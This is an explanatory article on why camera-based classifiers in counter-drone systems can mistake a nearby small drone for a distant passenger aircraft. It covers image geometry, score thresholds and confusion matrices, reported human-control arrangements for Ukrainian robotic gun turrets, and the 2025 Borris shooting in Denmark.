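# Image-recognition errors in automated aircraft identification: confusing small drones with large passenger aircraft

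## What an automated aircraft identification system does

An automated aircraft identification system uses sensors and software to classify objects in the sky, such as drones, airliners, helicopters and birds. Airports and armies use these systems mostly against drones. A counter-drone system typically combines radar with cameras, and some can also jam a drone or shoot it down. The camera images are processed by a classifier, a program that engineers train on example images to assign a new image, or part of one, to a class.

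Because a camera measures angles, a small drone a few hundred metres away can cover the same few pixels as an airliner many kilometres away, and the classifier may label the airliner a drone. The harm depends on what that label triggers. A siren wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, but a gun could kill everyone on board. The stages around the classifier therefore matter about as much as the classifier itself.

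### From speck to shot

Suppose a system guarding a bridge has a radar, a camera on a motorised mount and a machine gun, and something appears low over the river at dusk.

The first stage is detection. The radar picks up an echo at some bearing and distance, or software finds a patch of pixels in the video that differs from the sky behind it. The system has not yet identified the object, so it passes on only a position and, from the camera, a time-stamped box around the patch.

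Tracking joins the boxes from successive frames into the history of one object. The software predicts where the box should be in the next frame, searches for a detection near that spot and links the two if they match closely enough. The resulting track consists of an identity number, a path across the view and a set of small cropped images. Mistakes at this stage are easy to overlook. If two objects cross in the picture and the software swaps their tracks, an airliner can end up with the label that the classifier gave to a drone a second earlier.

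The classifier takes the cropped images and returns a score for each class. A decision rule then combines those scores with any other data the designers have included, and determines whether the system ignores the object, keeps watching it, raises an alert, or points the weapon and requests permission to fire.

To engage a target, the system turns its track into an aim point. It needs the target's distance to do this, because the gun has to fire at where the target will be when the bullet arrives. A heavy machine-gun bullet takes roughly a second and a half to cover a kilometre, and a drone at 300 km/h travels about 125 metres in that time. *Зенітно-кулеметний батальйон на Сумщині отримав партію роботизованих турелей* (2026), an LB.ua news report on a delivery of robotic gun turrets, quotes a Ukrainian soldier who said his unit's turret uses a laser rangefinder to measure the distance to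 within half a metre and a ballistic calculator to work out the lead with an error of no more than a metre.

That aiming is impressive, but it isn't evidence that the label is right, because the same calculation would work on an airliner within range. In the soldier's account, the distance goes to the ballistic calculator. He does not mention anyone using it to check what the object is, even though a single picture lacks that information.

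### How a classifier arrives at a score

Engineers start with a large set of images that people have labelled. The classifier is usually a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. For each image, the network produces one raw number per class. A standard formula called the softmax turns these into scores between 0 and 1 by raising e to the power of each raw number, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

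If the raw numbers for one image are 2 for drone, 1 for airliner, 0 for helicopter and −1 for bird, the scores are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. During training, the program uses these scores and the true label to compute a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class. The penalty is 0.44 if the image shows a drone and 1.44 if it shows an airliner. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this process over the whole training set many times. Engineers then test the classifier on images that they kept out of training.

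It is tempting to read a drone score of 0.64 as a 64% chance that the object is a drone. That reading is wrong, or at least unearned, for a few reasons:

- The scores have to add up to 1 across the classes on offer. A balloon has no class here, so the formula spreads its whole score over drone, airliner, helicopter and bird.
- The score reflects the mix of images in training. Drones might make up half of the training set and a tiny fraction of what flies over a city.
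- Neural networks often give scores close to 1 to images that they get wrong.

Engineers can calibrate the scores, which means rescaling them so that, on test images, nine in ten objects with a drone score of 0.9 are drones. The calibration holds only for images that resemble the test images.

### How a threshold turns the score into an action

The system needs a threshold to turn its scores into a label. A simple rule would label the object a drone if the drone score reaches 0.50, and otherwise give it whichever of the other labels scores highest. Since a camera takes many frames per second, a sensible system combines the scores along the object's track before applying the rule. A tester should likewise count one flight of one aircraft through the view (a pass) as one trial, however many frames it fills.

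In a hypothetical test with 1,000 passes and a threshold of 0.50, the confusion matrix has the true classes as rows and the system's labels as columns.

| True class | Drone | Airliner | Helicopter | Bird | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 364 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 400 |
| Airliner | 6 | 282 | 9 | 3 | 300 |
| Helicopter | 5 | 7 | 86 | 2 | 100 |
| Bird | 22 | 1 | 1 | 176 | 200 |

The correct labels lie on the diagonal and add up to 908, an overall accuracy of 90.8%. That figure is nearly useless for deciding whether to let the system fire, because accuracy gives the same weight to mistaking a bird for a helicopter as to mistaking an airliner for a drone.

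Reading along a row shows what happens to objects of one true class. Of the 300 airliners, 6 received the label "drone", which is 2%. This is the airliner-as-drone error, the one that could lead to a passenger aircraft coming under fire. Of the 400 drones, 12 received the label "airliner", or 3%. This is the drone-as-airliner error, and it lets an attacker through. (So do the 24 drones that went down as helicopters or birds, though those mistakes have other causes and other cures.)

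Reading down a column shows what the objects given that label actually were. In this test, the system labelled 397 objects "drone", of which 364 were drones and 6 were airliners. Those proportions depend on how many aircraft of each kind the testers flew. At a site with more airliners and fewer drones, airliners would make up a larger share of the "drone" column, even with the same classifier.

Now move the threshold and keep everything else the same. The figures are again invented, but the pattern is general.

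| Threshold | Airliners labelled drone (of 300) | Drones labelled airliner (of 400) | Drones labelled drone (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 21 | 4 | 384 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 12 | 364 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 31 | 318 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 74 | 236 |

Raising the threshold protects airliners but lets more drones through. Some airliners and drones produce images with nearly the same score, so any threshold will misclassify some of them. Only better information, such as a sharper image or a distance measurement, can separate them. The people responsible for the weapon should set the threshold, because that means judging which error is worse.

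The zero in the bottom row may also understate the true error rate. A classifier that mislabels one airliner in 200 would still make no mistakes in 300 passes more than a fifth of the time.

### Who fires

The same classifier can sit inside systems that do very different things with its output.

- Some systems only alert. The label appears on a screen and people decide what to do about it. An airliner-as-drone error costs time and, if it happens often, the operators' trust.
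- Others aim while a person fires. The software picks out the target, follows it and points the weapon, and a person presses the button. The error now puts a gun on an airliner and a prompt in front of an operator.
- Others fire by themselves, or fire unless a person stops them in time. This is automated engagement in the full sense, and the error can go all the way to a shot.

One system can work in more than one of these ways, with a different threshold for each. A drone score of 0.30 might be high enough to trigger an alert but far too low to justify pointing a gun.

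Ukraine's robotic gun turrets are the obvious current example, but they are not easy to place on this list. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced on 4 October 2026 that twelve were in place, including around Kyiv. The Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* reported that Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said a day later that the turrets had shot down jet-powered drones, including the Geran-5. This was notable because jet drones are faster than most of the interceptor drones Ukraine relies on. Ihnat also confirmed that the Kyiv turrets are Sky Sentinels, according to РБК-Украина's *В Киеве работает более 12 турелей Sky Sentinel*. The Sky Sentinel is a Ukrainian design with a heavy machine gun on a computer-controlled base.

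By late October the Defence Ministry was claiming that turrets had shot down dozens of drones over Kyiv in a month, according to OBOZ.UA's *Знищили десятки ворожих дронів*. The ministry also credited turrets in its private air-defence project with more than 60 targets. That number is less reliable because the ministry had earlier given it for all private teams, as Vivdych (2026) points out in *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv*. Фокус's *Турелі для протидії дронам РФ* puts the turrets' effectiveness at 85%. All of these figures concern how many drones the guns brought down. They don't include how often the software mistook something else for a drone, so they can't be used to reconstruct a confusion matrix.

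The accounts agree on most of the steps. Illia Kabachynskyi, in *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones*, a feature for the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, describes a crew feeding radar data to the turret, which then detects the target, locks on, follows its path and calculates the shot. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an Air Force reserve officer, gave a similar sequence in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026), in which radar tracks the drone and machine vision then computes where the burst should meet it.

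The accounts differ on whether the turret fires without an operator. In Kabachynskyi's account, it also fires "All on its own". Babel's *Ukrainian military shoots down Russian jet UAVs from robotic turrets* paraphrases Ihnat as saying that the turrets can open fire without direct operator intervention. The summary of the U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026), a paper on the turret, also describes it as detecting, tracking and engaging targets autonomously.

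More detailed reports conflict with this. Інше ТВ's *Україна випробувала ШІ-турель для перехоплення російських дронів* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov described a turret that finds and follows drones and computes their path, so the operator only has to press a button to confirm the kill. He did not name the turret, so it may be a different model. But journalists from BBC News Ukraine later visited the Kyiv positions and the underground command post, and their report, reposted in Інше ТВ's *Як бойові лазери і приватні ППО закривають небо України від ворога* (2026), says Sky Sentinel works the same way, with the machine turning and aiming and a remote operator confirming. The journalists also saw operators steering turrets onto targets with game joysticks, so evidently some aiming is still done by hand. UA.News' *A laser designed to shoot down Russian Shahed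 drones* (2026), which summarises the BBC report, adds that opening fire requires approval from the Air Command and the duty officer. It does not specify whether they approve each target or a whole raid.

Some of the conflict probably comes from loose wording. A representative of Carmine Sky, the company that runs the Kyiv turrets, told the BBC journalists that the turret is fully robotic and needs no operator, then explained that the operator controls it from a command post. He meant that nobody stands at the gun. Ihnat may have meant much the same. ITC.ua's *Hunter of «Shahed»*, a trade-press article, describes Sky Sentinel both as working without any human intervention and as requiring human authorization before it fires.

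The Kyiv turrets most likely belong with the systems that aim automatically while a person fires. The evidence comes from people who operate the guns or went to see them, and it specifies who presses which button, but none of it is an official statement that names Sky Sentinel. If Kabachynskyi's description of the hardware is right, pressing the button is an operating practice that an order or a software update could change. Anyone approving such a system would therefore need to approve a particular mode of operation as well as the model.

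The approval also has to happen quickly. Carmine Sky puts the turret's effective range at 2 km in good weather and 500 metres in fog. A drone flying straight at the gun at 400 km/h covers 2 km in 18 seconds and 500 metres in 4.5 seconds.

Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022, so turrets that entered service after that have operated with little or no passenger traffic overhead, and their record does not show whether they can recognize airliners. Kabachynskyi writes that Sky Sentinel has to tell a bird from a Shahed, the Russian attack drone, but does not mention passenger aircraft. That omission may be reasonable for wartime Kyiv, but it would not be near a working airport, where aircraft on final approach come well within the range of a heavy machine gun.

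There appears to be no publicly reported case of an image classifier causing fire on an airliner. In the well-known cases, crews working from radar data shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. At Borris in Denmark in September 2025, soldiers shot at a supposed drone, possibly while an airliner was passing over, according to Swissinfo's *Las Fuerzas Armadas danesas admiten fallos en un informe*. The lack of reported cases involving classifiers is weak reassurance because weapons that aim on a classifier's output are new, the best-known ones operate where airliners do not fly, and armed forces have little reason to publicise a near miss.

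## Working out what the camera can measure: size, distance and speed

A camera records the direction that light arrives from, but not how far the light has travelled. All that one picture gives about an object's size is therefore an angle. That angle is the object's apparent size, and for anything small in the view it is very nearly

apparent size = width / distance

with the answer in radians (one radian is about 57.3 degrees). An airliner with a wingspan of 35.8 metres, roughly that of an Airbus A320 or a Boeing 737, has an apparent size of 0.00358 radians at 10 km. That is a fifth of a degree, or about two-fifths of the width of the full Moon.

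A classifier works on pixels, so the angle needs converting:

pixels on target = focal length in pixels × width / distance

The focal length in pixels is the number of pixels that one radian covers near the middle of the picture, and it depends on both the lens and the sensor. It equals half the picture's width in pixels divided by the tangent of half the angle of view. A camera with a picture 4,000 pixels wide and a 60-degree view has a focal length of 2,000 / tan 30°, or about 3,464 pixels.

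| Object | Width | Distance | Apparent size | Pixels on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 35.8 m | 10 km | 0.00358 radians | 12.4 |
| Quadcopter | 0.35 m | 100 m | 0.00350 radians | 12.1 |

The difference is a third of a pixel, which is too little to rely on when the edges of both objects are blurred. Zooming in doesn't help distinguish them by size. A lens with twice the focal length doubles both numbers, to 24.8 and 24.2 pixels. The extra pixels may help by revealing wings or rotors, but the two objects still take up almost the same amount of the picture.

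An aircraft of any size in between could also span 12 pixels at the right distance. A Shahed attack drone, which is about 3.5 metres long, does so when seen from the side at 1 km.

### Why speed does not settle it

The camera also measures speed as an angle, so a few seconds of video may not distinguish an airliner from a small drone, even though the airliner is much faster. An airliner crossing the view at 200 m/s, 10 km away, moves through 0.02 radians each second, as does a quadcopter crossing at 2 m/s, 100 metres away. Both travel about 69 pixels per second and take just under a minute to cross the picture.

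Nor does it help if they fly straight at the camera.

| Time | Airliner's distance | Airliner's pixels | Quadcopter's distance | Quadcopter's pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 km | 12.4 | 100 m | 12.1 |
| 10 s | 8 km | 15.5 | 80 m | 15.2 |
| 25 s | 5 km | 24.8 | 50 m | 24.2 |
| 40 s | 2 km | 62.0 | 20 m | 60.6 |

In the last row, the image probably shows enough of the aircraft's shape to distinguish an airliner from a small drone. But at that point the airliner is 2 km away, which is the effective range Carmine Sky gives for its Kyiv turrets in good weather.

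Software can predict when an object will reach the camera without knowing its size or distance. It divides the object's width in the picture by the rate at which that width is growing, which gives the time until the object arrives. At the start of the table, this time is 50 seconds for both objects.

The two examples are a special case of a general result. Take a point that lies X metres to the side of the camera and Z metres in front of it. It appears at

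focal length × X / Z

pixels from the centre of the picture, and the same formula with height in place of X gives its vertical position. Now shrink the whole scene towards the camera by a factor of 100. X becomes X/100, Z becomes Z/100, and the hundreds cancel, so the point stays on the same pixel. If every point shrinks like this at every moment, the entire video stays the same. Objects in the shrunken scene cover a hundredth of the distance in each second, so they are also 100 times slower.

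One fixed camera therefore cannot tell a scene from a copy 100 times smaller and slower. Any other factor works as well as 100. Turning the camera to follow the object makes no difference, since that doesn't give it a new viewpoint. (Driving the camera along a road would, provided the software knew how far it had moved.)

This result concerns only geometry, so two other kinds of evidence can help distinguish a drone from an airliner. A quadcopter and an airliner have different shapes, which show up if the image has enough pixels. Also, some of the smaller, closer objects that would look the same as a distant airliner are physically impossible, or at least very unlikely.

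Speed can sometimes rule out an airliner. A video shows how many of its own widths an object covers each second. The airliner in the example covers 5.6 and the slow quadcopter 5.7. If the quadcopter speeds up to 15 m/s, it covers about 43. An airliner would have to fly at more than 1,500 m/s, over four times the speed of sound, to match that, so the object isn't an airliner.

A designer could allow the weapon to act only on objects that travel more than 20 times their own width per second. Large airliners stay below about 7, so the rule would protect them as long as the software measured their width correctly. It would also let through every drone that hovered or flew slowly, and an attacker who learned of the rule could keep a drone below the limit.

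### What breaks the tie

A second camera breaks the tie because the gap between the two cameras is a real length in metres, which doesn't shrink along with the imagined scene. Put the second camera one metre to the side of the first, pointing the same way. The object now appears at a slightly different place in each picture, and the shift is

focal length in pixels × spacing / distance

Between the two cameras' images, the quadcopter at 100 metres shifts by about 35 pixels and the airliner at 10 km by about 0.35. The cameras can't measure the airliner's distance precisely, because with an error of half a pixel, a shift of 0.35 pixels could correspond to any distance beyond about 4 km. They can still tell whether the object is 100 metres away.

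The calculation assumes that the cameras point in exactly the same direction and take their pictures at exactly the same time. Neither is trivial:

- If someone knocks one camera 0.57 degrees out of line, its picture shifts by about 34 pixels. An airliner at 10 km can then show the same shift as a drone at 100 metres.
- If one camera records half a second late, an object crossing at 69 pixels per second shifts by 35 pixels in the meantime. Even a delay of a hundredth of a second produces twice the airliner's true shift.

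Engineers can check the alignment against stars or a distant mast, which should show almost no shift. They can also move the cameras further apart. With 10 metres between them, the airliner's shift grows to 3.5 pixels and the quadcopter's to about 346, so small errors affect the distance estimate less.

Measuring the distance with a laser or radar is a more direct way to determine an object's size. The object's width is the number of pixels it spans times the distance, divided by the focal length in pixels. An object that spans twelve pixels is about 35 metres wide if it is 10 km away, but about 35 centimetres wide if it is 100 metres away.

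Without a second camera or a known distance, the software has to look for behaviour that only one of the candidates is capable of. The obvious example is hovering, since an airliner can't stop in the air. But an airliner heading straight for the camera also stays at the same point in the picture, and at 10 km it grows by only a quarter of a pixel in the first second, so the software has to watch for several seconds before it can identify a hover. Even then, a light that neither moves nor grows may not be a drone. DroneXL's *denmark quietly debunks drone sightings* (2025) quotes Mick West, a writer who investigates sightings of unidentified objects, on what typically causes such reports. On his list, the "large stationary drone" is a bright star, and the "two small drones" are planes far behind the place they seem to be over.

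Sharp turns are better evidence. If a quadcopter goes from 2 m/s in one direction to 2 m/s in the opposite direction in one second, its average acceleration is 4 m/s². To produce the same video, an airliner would need 100 times that acceleration, about 40 times the acceleration of gravity, which would break its wings off.

Haze helps a little with judging distance in daylight, because air scatters light and makes a distant object fade towards the brightness of the sky behind it. Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast with the sky. When visibility is 20 km, an airliner at 10 km keeps about 14% of its contrast and a drone at 100 metres keeps 98%. On a very clear day, with visibility of 100 km, the airliner keeps 68%. But the object's original contrast is unknown, and a pale drone against white cloud has very little at any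 distance.

An object's motion can identify it as a drone but almost never as an airliner, because airliners fly straight and smoothly nearly all the time, and a small drone can do that too.

### Why night makes it harder

In daylight, a 12-pixel image may still show a trace of wings or a tail, but after dark an ordinary camera records mostly lights. An airliner has a red light on its left wingtip, a green one on its right and a white one at the back, along with flashing lights. Many drones also have red, green and white lights.

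A lamp is effectively a point, so its image has no shape to classify. If the lamp is bright, its image spreads into neighbouring pixels, forming a blob whose size depends on the brightness and exposure time rather than on the size of the aircraft. The formula for wingspan also applies to the gap between two lamps, so a red and a green light 12 pixels apart in the image could be 35 metres apart at 10 km or 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres.

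In clear air, a lamp at 100 metres looks as bright as one 10,000 times stronger at 10 km, so brightness gives the distance only if the lamp's strength is already known. Flashes can help if the software recognises the pattern of a particular aircraft, but their timing alone doesn't distinguish a small aircraft nearby from a large one far away. A thermal camera, which records heat, can recover some of the outline but not the distance.

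People have the same difficulty. Folketinget's *Talepapir* (2025), speaking notes for a Danish parliamentary hearing on drone sightings, acknowledges that some people who reported a drone had seen a small plane or light from a wind turbine blade.

### The shooting at Borris

On the evening of 28 September 2025, Danish soldiers at Borris, a military camp and firing range in western Jutland, fired 43 rifle shots at what they took to be a drone. A Dash 8-400, a twin-propeller passenger aircraft operated by the Norwegian airline Widerøe, was flying past on its way to Billund airport. None of the shots hit the aircraft. The army says the soldiers were firing at something else, but the published evidence is inconclusive.

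The soldiers had some reason to expect drones, because they were guarding Ukrainian trainees and their unit had reported drones over the camp on earlier days. According to *Dansk hærsjef innrømmer* (Grimnes, 2026), written for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, the first report came on the night before 24 September and described a drone 30 metres up, shining a light on a building. The following night, soldiers fired nine shots at several supposed drones over the range and missed.

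The military's first detailed public timeline of the evening kept the airliner and the shots well apart. It appears in Forsvarskommandoen's *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), a summary that the Danish Defence Command dated 3 June 2026:

- At about 20:05, a member of staff noticed a flying object. Shortly afterwards, a check on a flight-tracking service showed a commercial aircraft at 2,800 metres.
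- At about 20:15, people in several parts of the camp saw an object overhead. Witnesses put it at 150 to 200 metres, and said it filled most or all of the rifle sight when they aimed at it.
- At about 20:20, when the object had passed the camp and was out over the range, several soldiers fired on the duty officer's order.

The summary adds that the sky was starlit and that the soldiers were experienced shots who had watched the target for about five minutes. It reports that no relevant flights were found over Borris at 20:20 and says it is unlikely that anyone fired on a manned aircraft by mistake. When the chief of defence, Michael Hyldgaard, presented the findings on 19 June, he said without qualification that there had been no shots at a manned aircraft, according to B.T.'s *Rapport giver ikke svar på hvor droner over Danmark kom fra* (2026).

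Less than two weeks later, the Danish broadcaster TV 2 found witnesses whose times didn't fit. sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026), a trade-press account of TV 2's reporting, quotes a Messenger message that local resident Helge Madsen sent at 20:09: "They just shot at a plane over the Borris camp". Madsen and his wife had seen something with flashing lights pass over the military area shortly before they heard the shots. Flight data put the Widerøe aircraft over the camp between 20:06 and 20:07. Another witness, Michael Knuhtsen, said he saw the aircraft at 20:05, and he rang the police at 20:15 to report gunfire and a suspected drone.

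The message is strong evidence of when the shots were fired, because it was sent eleven minutes before the first shots in the army's account. It is weaker evidence of the target, because Madsen saw lights and then heard shots, and he may simply have connected the two. A post in *Copenhagen airport closure due to reported drone activity*, a Metabunk forum discussion, relays a further claim from TV 2's reporting that residents heard no gunfire later in the evening. *Flyselskab reagerer på nye detaljer fra naboer, der hørte skud i dronesagen* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026) reported that the airline called the new information disturbing and said it expected the Danish authorities to respond. The defence minister, Jeppe Bruus, asked the Defence Command to look again.

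The army published its correction on 1 October 2026. According to Grimnes, army chief Peter Boysen told a press conference that the soldiers had fired between 20:06 and 20:08, as the aircraft passed, but not towards it.

B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026) traces the new times to a video and a phone record. A soldier recorded the video at 20:06 and believes the shooting began just afterwards. Records from the telecoms company TDC show a phone call at 20:07:57, which investigators think came after the last shot. The army had arrived at the same two-minute window before it wrote an earlier account in November 2025, but it put 20:20 in that account. The new report doesn't explain why.

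The army's case that the airliner was not the target now rests on a few points:

- The soldiers say they are certain that they fired at drones, in a completely different direction from the aircraft.
- The aircraft was at 2,100 metres, according to the corrected report, and came no closer to the soldiers than about 2,700 metres.
- The ammunition could reach a height of about 1,900 metres at most.

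The last two points concern the danger to the passengers. If they are right, the shots could not have hit the aircraft, but people can fire at a target that is out of range, especially if they believe it is much closer. Only the soldiers' testimony is evidence of what they were aiming at. B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender fejl men afviser skud mod fly* (2026) quotes the new report, in which the army still concludes that the target was "one or more flying objects", probably drones.

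The correction also weakens the original reason for thinking there were two objects. In June the airliner came first and the drone ten minutes later. If the shooting was over by 20:08, the object people saw at 20:15 can't have been the target, unless that time is wrong as well. If the soldiers watched their target for five minutes, they must have started between about 20:01 and 20:03, before the first sighting in the summary.

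Other evidence points towards the airliner. MTV Uutiset's *DR*, a Finnish news item about a documentary by the Danish broadcaster DR, reports that military papers described the supposed drone as a fixed-wing, propeller-driven object with white, green and red lights. The Widerøe aircraft fits that description. Militarnyi's *Hybrid War Against Ourselves* adds that, according to DR, the sound of the aircraft's propellers matched too. These similarities are suggestive, but some drones also have fixed wings, propellers and coloured lights.

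The confusion could easily have arisen because a small drone nearby can look as wide as a distant airliner. A Dash 8-400 has a wingspan of 28.4 metres, so at 2,800 metres its apparent size is 28.4 / 2,800, or 0.0101 radians, slightly wider than the full Moon. An object 1.5 metres wide looks the same size at 150 metres, as does one 2 metres wide at 200 metres. Using the army's later figure of 2,700 metres for the closest distance changes these widths only slightly, to 1.6 and 2.1 metres, which are believable for a fixed-wing drone.

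The speed would also have looked right for a drone. Assuming the airliner was flying at 150 m/s, it crossed the sky at the same rate as a drone flying at 8 to 11 m/s at the height the witnesses gave. That is 29 to 39 km/h, an ordinary speed for a drone.

These figures show only that people could have confused the two. Witnesses said the object filled most or all of the view through their rifle sight, which counts against the airliner. A typical rifle sight with fourfold magnification shows a field about 6 or 7 degrees wide, and the Dash 8 at 2,800 metres would have filled only about a tenth of it. This is a rough check because the summary doesn't name the sight.

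The same detail is equally hard to reconcile with a small drone at 150 to 200 metres. At that distance, an object would have to be roughly 16 to 24 metres wide to fill such a sight, and 8 to 12 metres wide to fill half of it. Either the object was far closer than the witnesses thought, or it was far larger than a small drone, or it filled much less of the sight than they remembered. The summary gives the 150 to 200 metres as the witnesses' description, not as an instrument measurement, and someone seeing unfamiliar lights at night can estimate their height only by assuming a size.

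By the military's account, people saw the object, judged it to be a drone without using a classifier, and fired on an officer's order. Borris therefore provides no evidence about the error rate of any software, but it does show that the ambiguity can remain after several people have observed an object and a flight-tracking service has been checked. Forsvarskommandoen says its forces need, among other things, equipment for measuring the distance to an object.

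## Finding where the classifier fails: small images and unfamiliar viewing angles

A single camera cannot measure an object's distance, but it records how many pixels the object spans. Many systems discard that number before classifying the image.

A step called crop-and-resize removes information about how large the object appeared in the original image. Most classifiers accept images of only one size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so the software cuts out the box around the object and stretches or shrinks it to fit. It enlarges a 12-pixel aircraft almost 19 times and a 200-pixel aircraft by 12%, so both enter the classifier at the same size.

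Enlarging an image adds no detail. The software fills a square of about 50,000 pixels by blending the original 144, which produces a smooth blur.

Without the original width of the box, the decision rule can't use a measured distance to work out that the "drone" is 35 metres wide. The designer can easily fix this by keeping that width and passing it to the decision rule along with the distance.

### Shrinking inside the network

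Some systems run the network on the whole frame instead, which keeps the object's size relative to the picture but creates a different problem. Every few layers, the network halves the width and height of the grid of numbers it passes on. This downsampling saves computation and lets later layers combine information from wider areas. The stride is the number of input pixels between adjacent grid cells.

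| Stride | Cells across a 12-pixel aircraft | Cells across a 200-pixel aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 50 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 25 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 12.5 |
| 32 | 0.375 | 6.25 |

At a stride of 32, the small aircraft fills less than half the width of one cell, and that cell mostly describes sky. A network can still learn to preserve a small dark cross, because each cell holds many numbers and draws on an overlapping patch of the image, but it is unlikely to learn this from photographs in which the objects are large. *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017) reports this problem in a study of a robot's vision. As an operator moved objects away from the robot, the classifier failed mostly on the distant ones, which the paper attributes to training sets that show objects close up.

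Many detectors also shrink the image before it reaches the network's first layer. If a detector reduces an image from 4,000 pixels wide to 640, an aircraft 12 pixels wide becomes less than 2 pixels wide. Anyone assessing a system should therefore check how many pixels the aircraft covers at the network's input, because the camera's specification doesn't include this number.

Crop-and-resize avoids this loss because a 224-pixel crop still spans seven cells at a stride of 32. A sensible design uses the crop and also passes on the box's original width.

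### What AVID measured

Some of the most detailed recent measurements at this scale concern birds and drones. Raghavan, Rao and Selvi (2026), in *AVID*, assembled 32,040 pairs of frames from 115 videos, with one frame in each pair from an ordinary camera and the other from an infrared camera, both on the ground. The frames contain 20,481 marked drones and 15,471 marked birds but no marked airliners, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a classifier mistakes an airliner for a drone.

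The targets are tiny, and 68.1% of them measure 8 to 16 pixels. Only 103 are smaller, and none exceeds 48 pixels. Size here is the square root of the bounding box's width times its height.

Raghavan and colleagues did not test a trained detector. They wanted to know how far birds and drones differ in the images themselves, and proceeded in steps:

- They cut out a square 1.5 times as wide as each target, turned it grey and resized it to 24 by 24 pixels.
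- They reduced those 576 pixel values to eight numbers with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the patterns that vary most between images.
- They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the birds' numbers and another to the drones', and calculated how much the two overlapped.

With birds and drones equally common, the measure of overlap is

error bound = 0.5 × e^(−D)

where D is the Bhattacharyya distance, which grows as the two distributions move apart. A bound of 0.5 means complete overlap, where a classifier could do no better than toss a coin. A bound near 0 means almost none.

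| Target size in pixels | Number of targets | Ordinary camera | Infrared camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8 | 103 | 0.098 | 0.040 |
| 8–12 | 6,783 | 0.089 | 0.143 |
| 12–16 | 17,706 | 0.148 | 0.198 |
| 16–20 | 7,269 | 0.137 | 0.217 |
| 20–24 | 2,155 | 0.053 | 0.133 |
| 24–28 | 1,189 | 0.019 | 0.039 |

The overlap in the ordinary camera's images rises about eightfold as the images shrink from 28 pixels to 12, as expected. Below 12 pixels it falls again, which is odd because a smaller image shouldn't be easier to identify.

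The dip may occur because the smallest targets come from only a few videos. A typical clip has about 300 frames, so two clips could easily supply all 103 targets under 8 pixels. If the birds came from one clip and the drones from another, any difference between the two skies would help the classifier tell them apart, since more than half of each crop lies outside the target's box. *AVID* does not establish the cause, but the dip is no reason to think a classifier does better on smaller targets.

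Poor image quality also increased the overlap. In a sample of 1,500 targets, the ordinary camera's bound rose from 0.148 to 0.375 under the most severe speckle noise (random grain that is stronger in brighter areas) and to 0.186 under the most severe blur. Mild blur lowered the bound slightly, perhaps by smoothing away irrelevant grain. Infrared was more resistant to noise, with its bound rising from 0.162 to 0.222 under speckle, but it was no more resistant to blur.

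For targets of 12 to 16 pixels, combining the two cameras gave a bound of 0.046, compared with 0.148 for the ordinary camera alone. Most of that gain may come from using sixteen numbers per target instead of eight. When Raghavan and colleagues kept the total at eight, the combined cameras' bound was 0.140, only slightly better than the ordinary camera's.

These figures are for a classifier that uses only eight numbers and a pair of fitted curves, and a good neural network might separate the same images better. Drones are probably harder to tell from airliners than from birds, because an airliner and a fixed-wing drone both have a body, two wings and a tail, whereas a bird and a quadcopter have quite different outlines.

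### An airliner from below, from the side and head-on

How much of that shared outline appears in the picture depends on the viewing angle. Take an airliner the size of an Airbus A320 at 10 km, and an invented but ordinary fixed-wing drone with a 3-metre span at 840 metres. In a camera with a focal length of 3,464 pixels, their parts have roughly these sizes:

| Part | Airliner, in pixels | Drone, in pixels |
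|---|---|---|
| Wingspan | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Length | 13.0 | 10.3 |
| Width of the body | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Fin above the body | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Thickness of the wing | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Engine under the wing | 0.7 | none |

In a small image taken from below, a small drone and an airliner both look like crosses with arms one or two pixels thick. The engines, the most obvious difference in a good photograph, are too small to show. The best remaining cue is the sweep of the wings. An A320's wingtips sit about 8 metres, or nearly 3 pixels, behind the point where the wings meet the body, while many small drones have straight wings. Others don't, such as the Shahed, which is close to a plain triangle.

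From the side, the wings of both the drone and the passenger aircraft almost disappear, and each looks like a line with a small bump at one end. The two lines differ a little in length but hardly at all in their proportions.

The head-on view is the worst. The wing is only a fifth of a pixel thick, so each pixel it crosses is about four-fifths sky. Haze that leaves the airliner 14% of its contrast, as in the earlier example, would leave the wing about 3%. In practice the wing, whose span accounted for the 12 pixels on target, may disappear from the image, leaving the end of the body as a dot 1 or 2 pixels wide.

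*Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) describes "accidental viewpoints", which hide an object's three-dimensional structure, as a significant barrier to recognition. A head-on view of an aircraft is close to an accidental viewpoint. It is also the view that matters most to a gun crew, because a drone attacking their position flies straight at the camera, and so does an airliner on approach to a runway behind it.

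### How classifiers cope with angles they have rarely met

People tend to photograph things from the same few angles. *Objaverse* (2022), a paper presenting a collection of 3D models, gives the example of a television, which hardly anyone photographs from the floor behind it. Aircraft photographs are probably biased towards side views taken from an airport fence.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Google's Inception-v3 classifier on images generated from 3D models of 20 vehicles and 10 street objects against a plain background. The classifier labelled 83% of the images correctly when the objects were at ordinary angles and distances. When the researchers chose rotation, position and distance at random, its median accuracy fell to about 3%.

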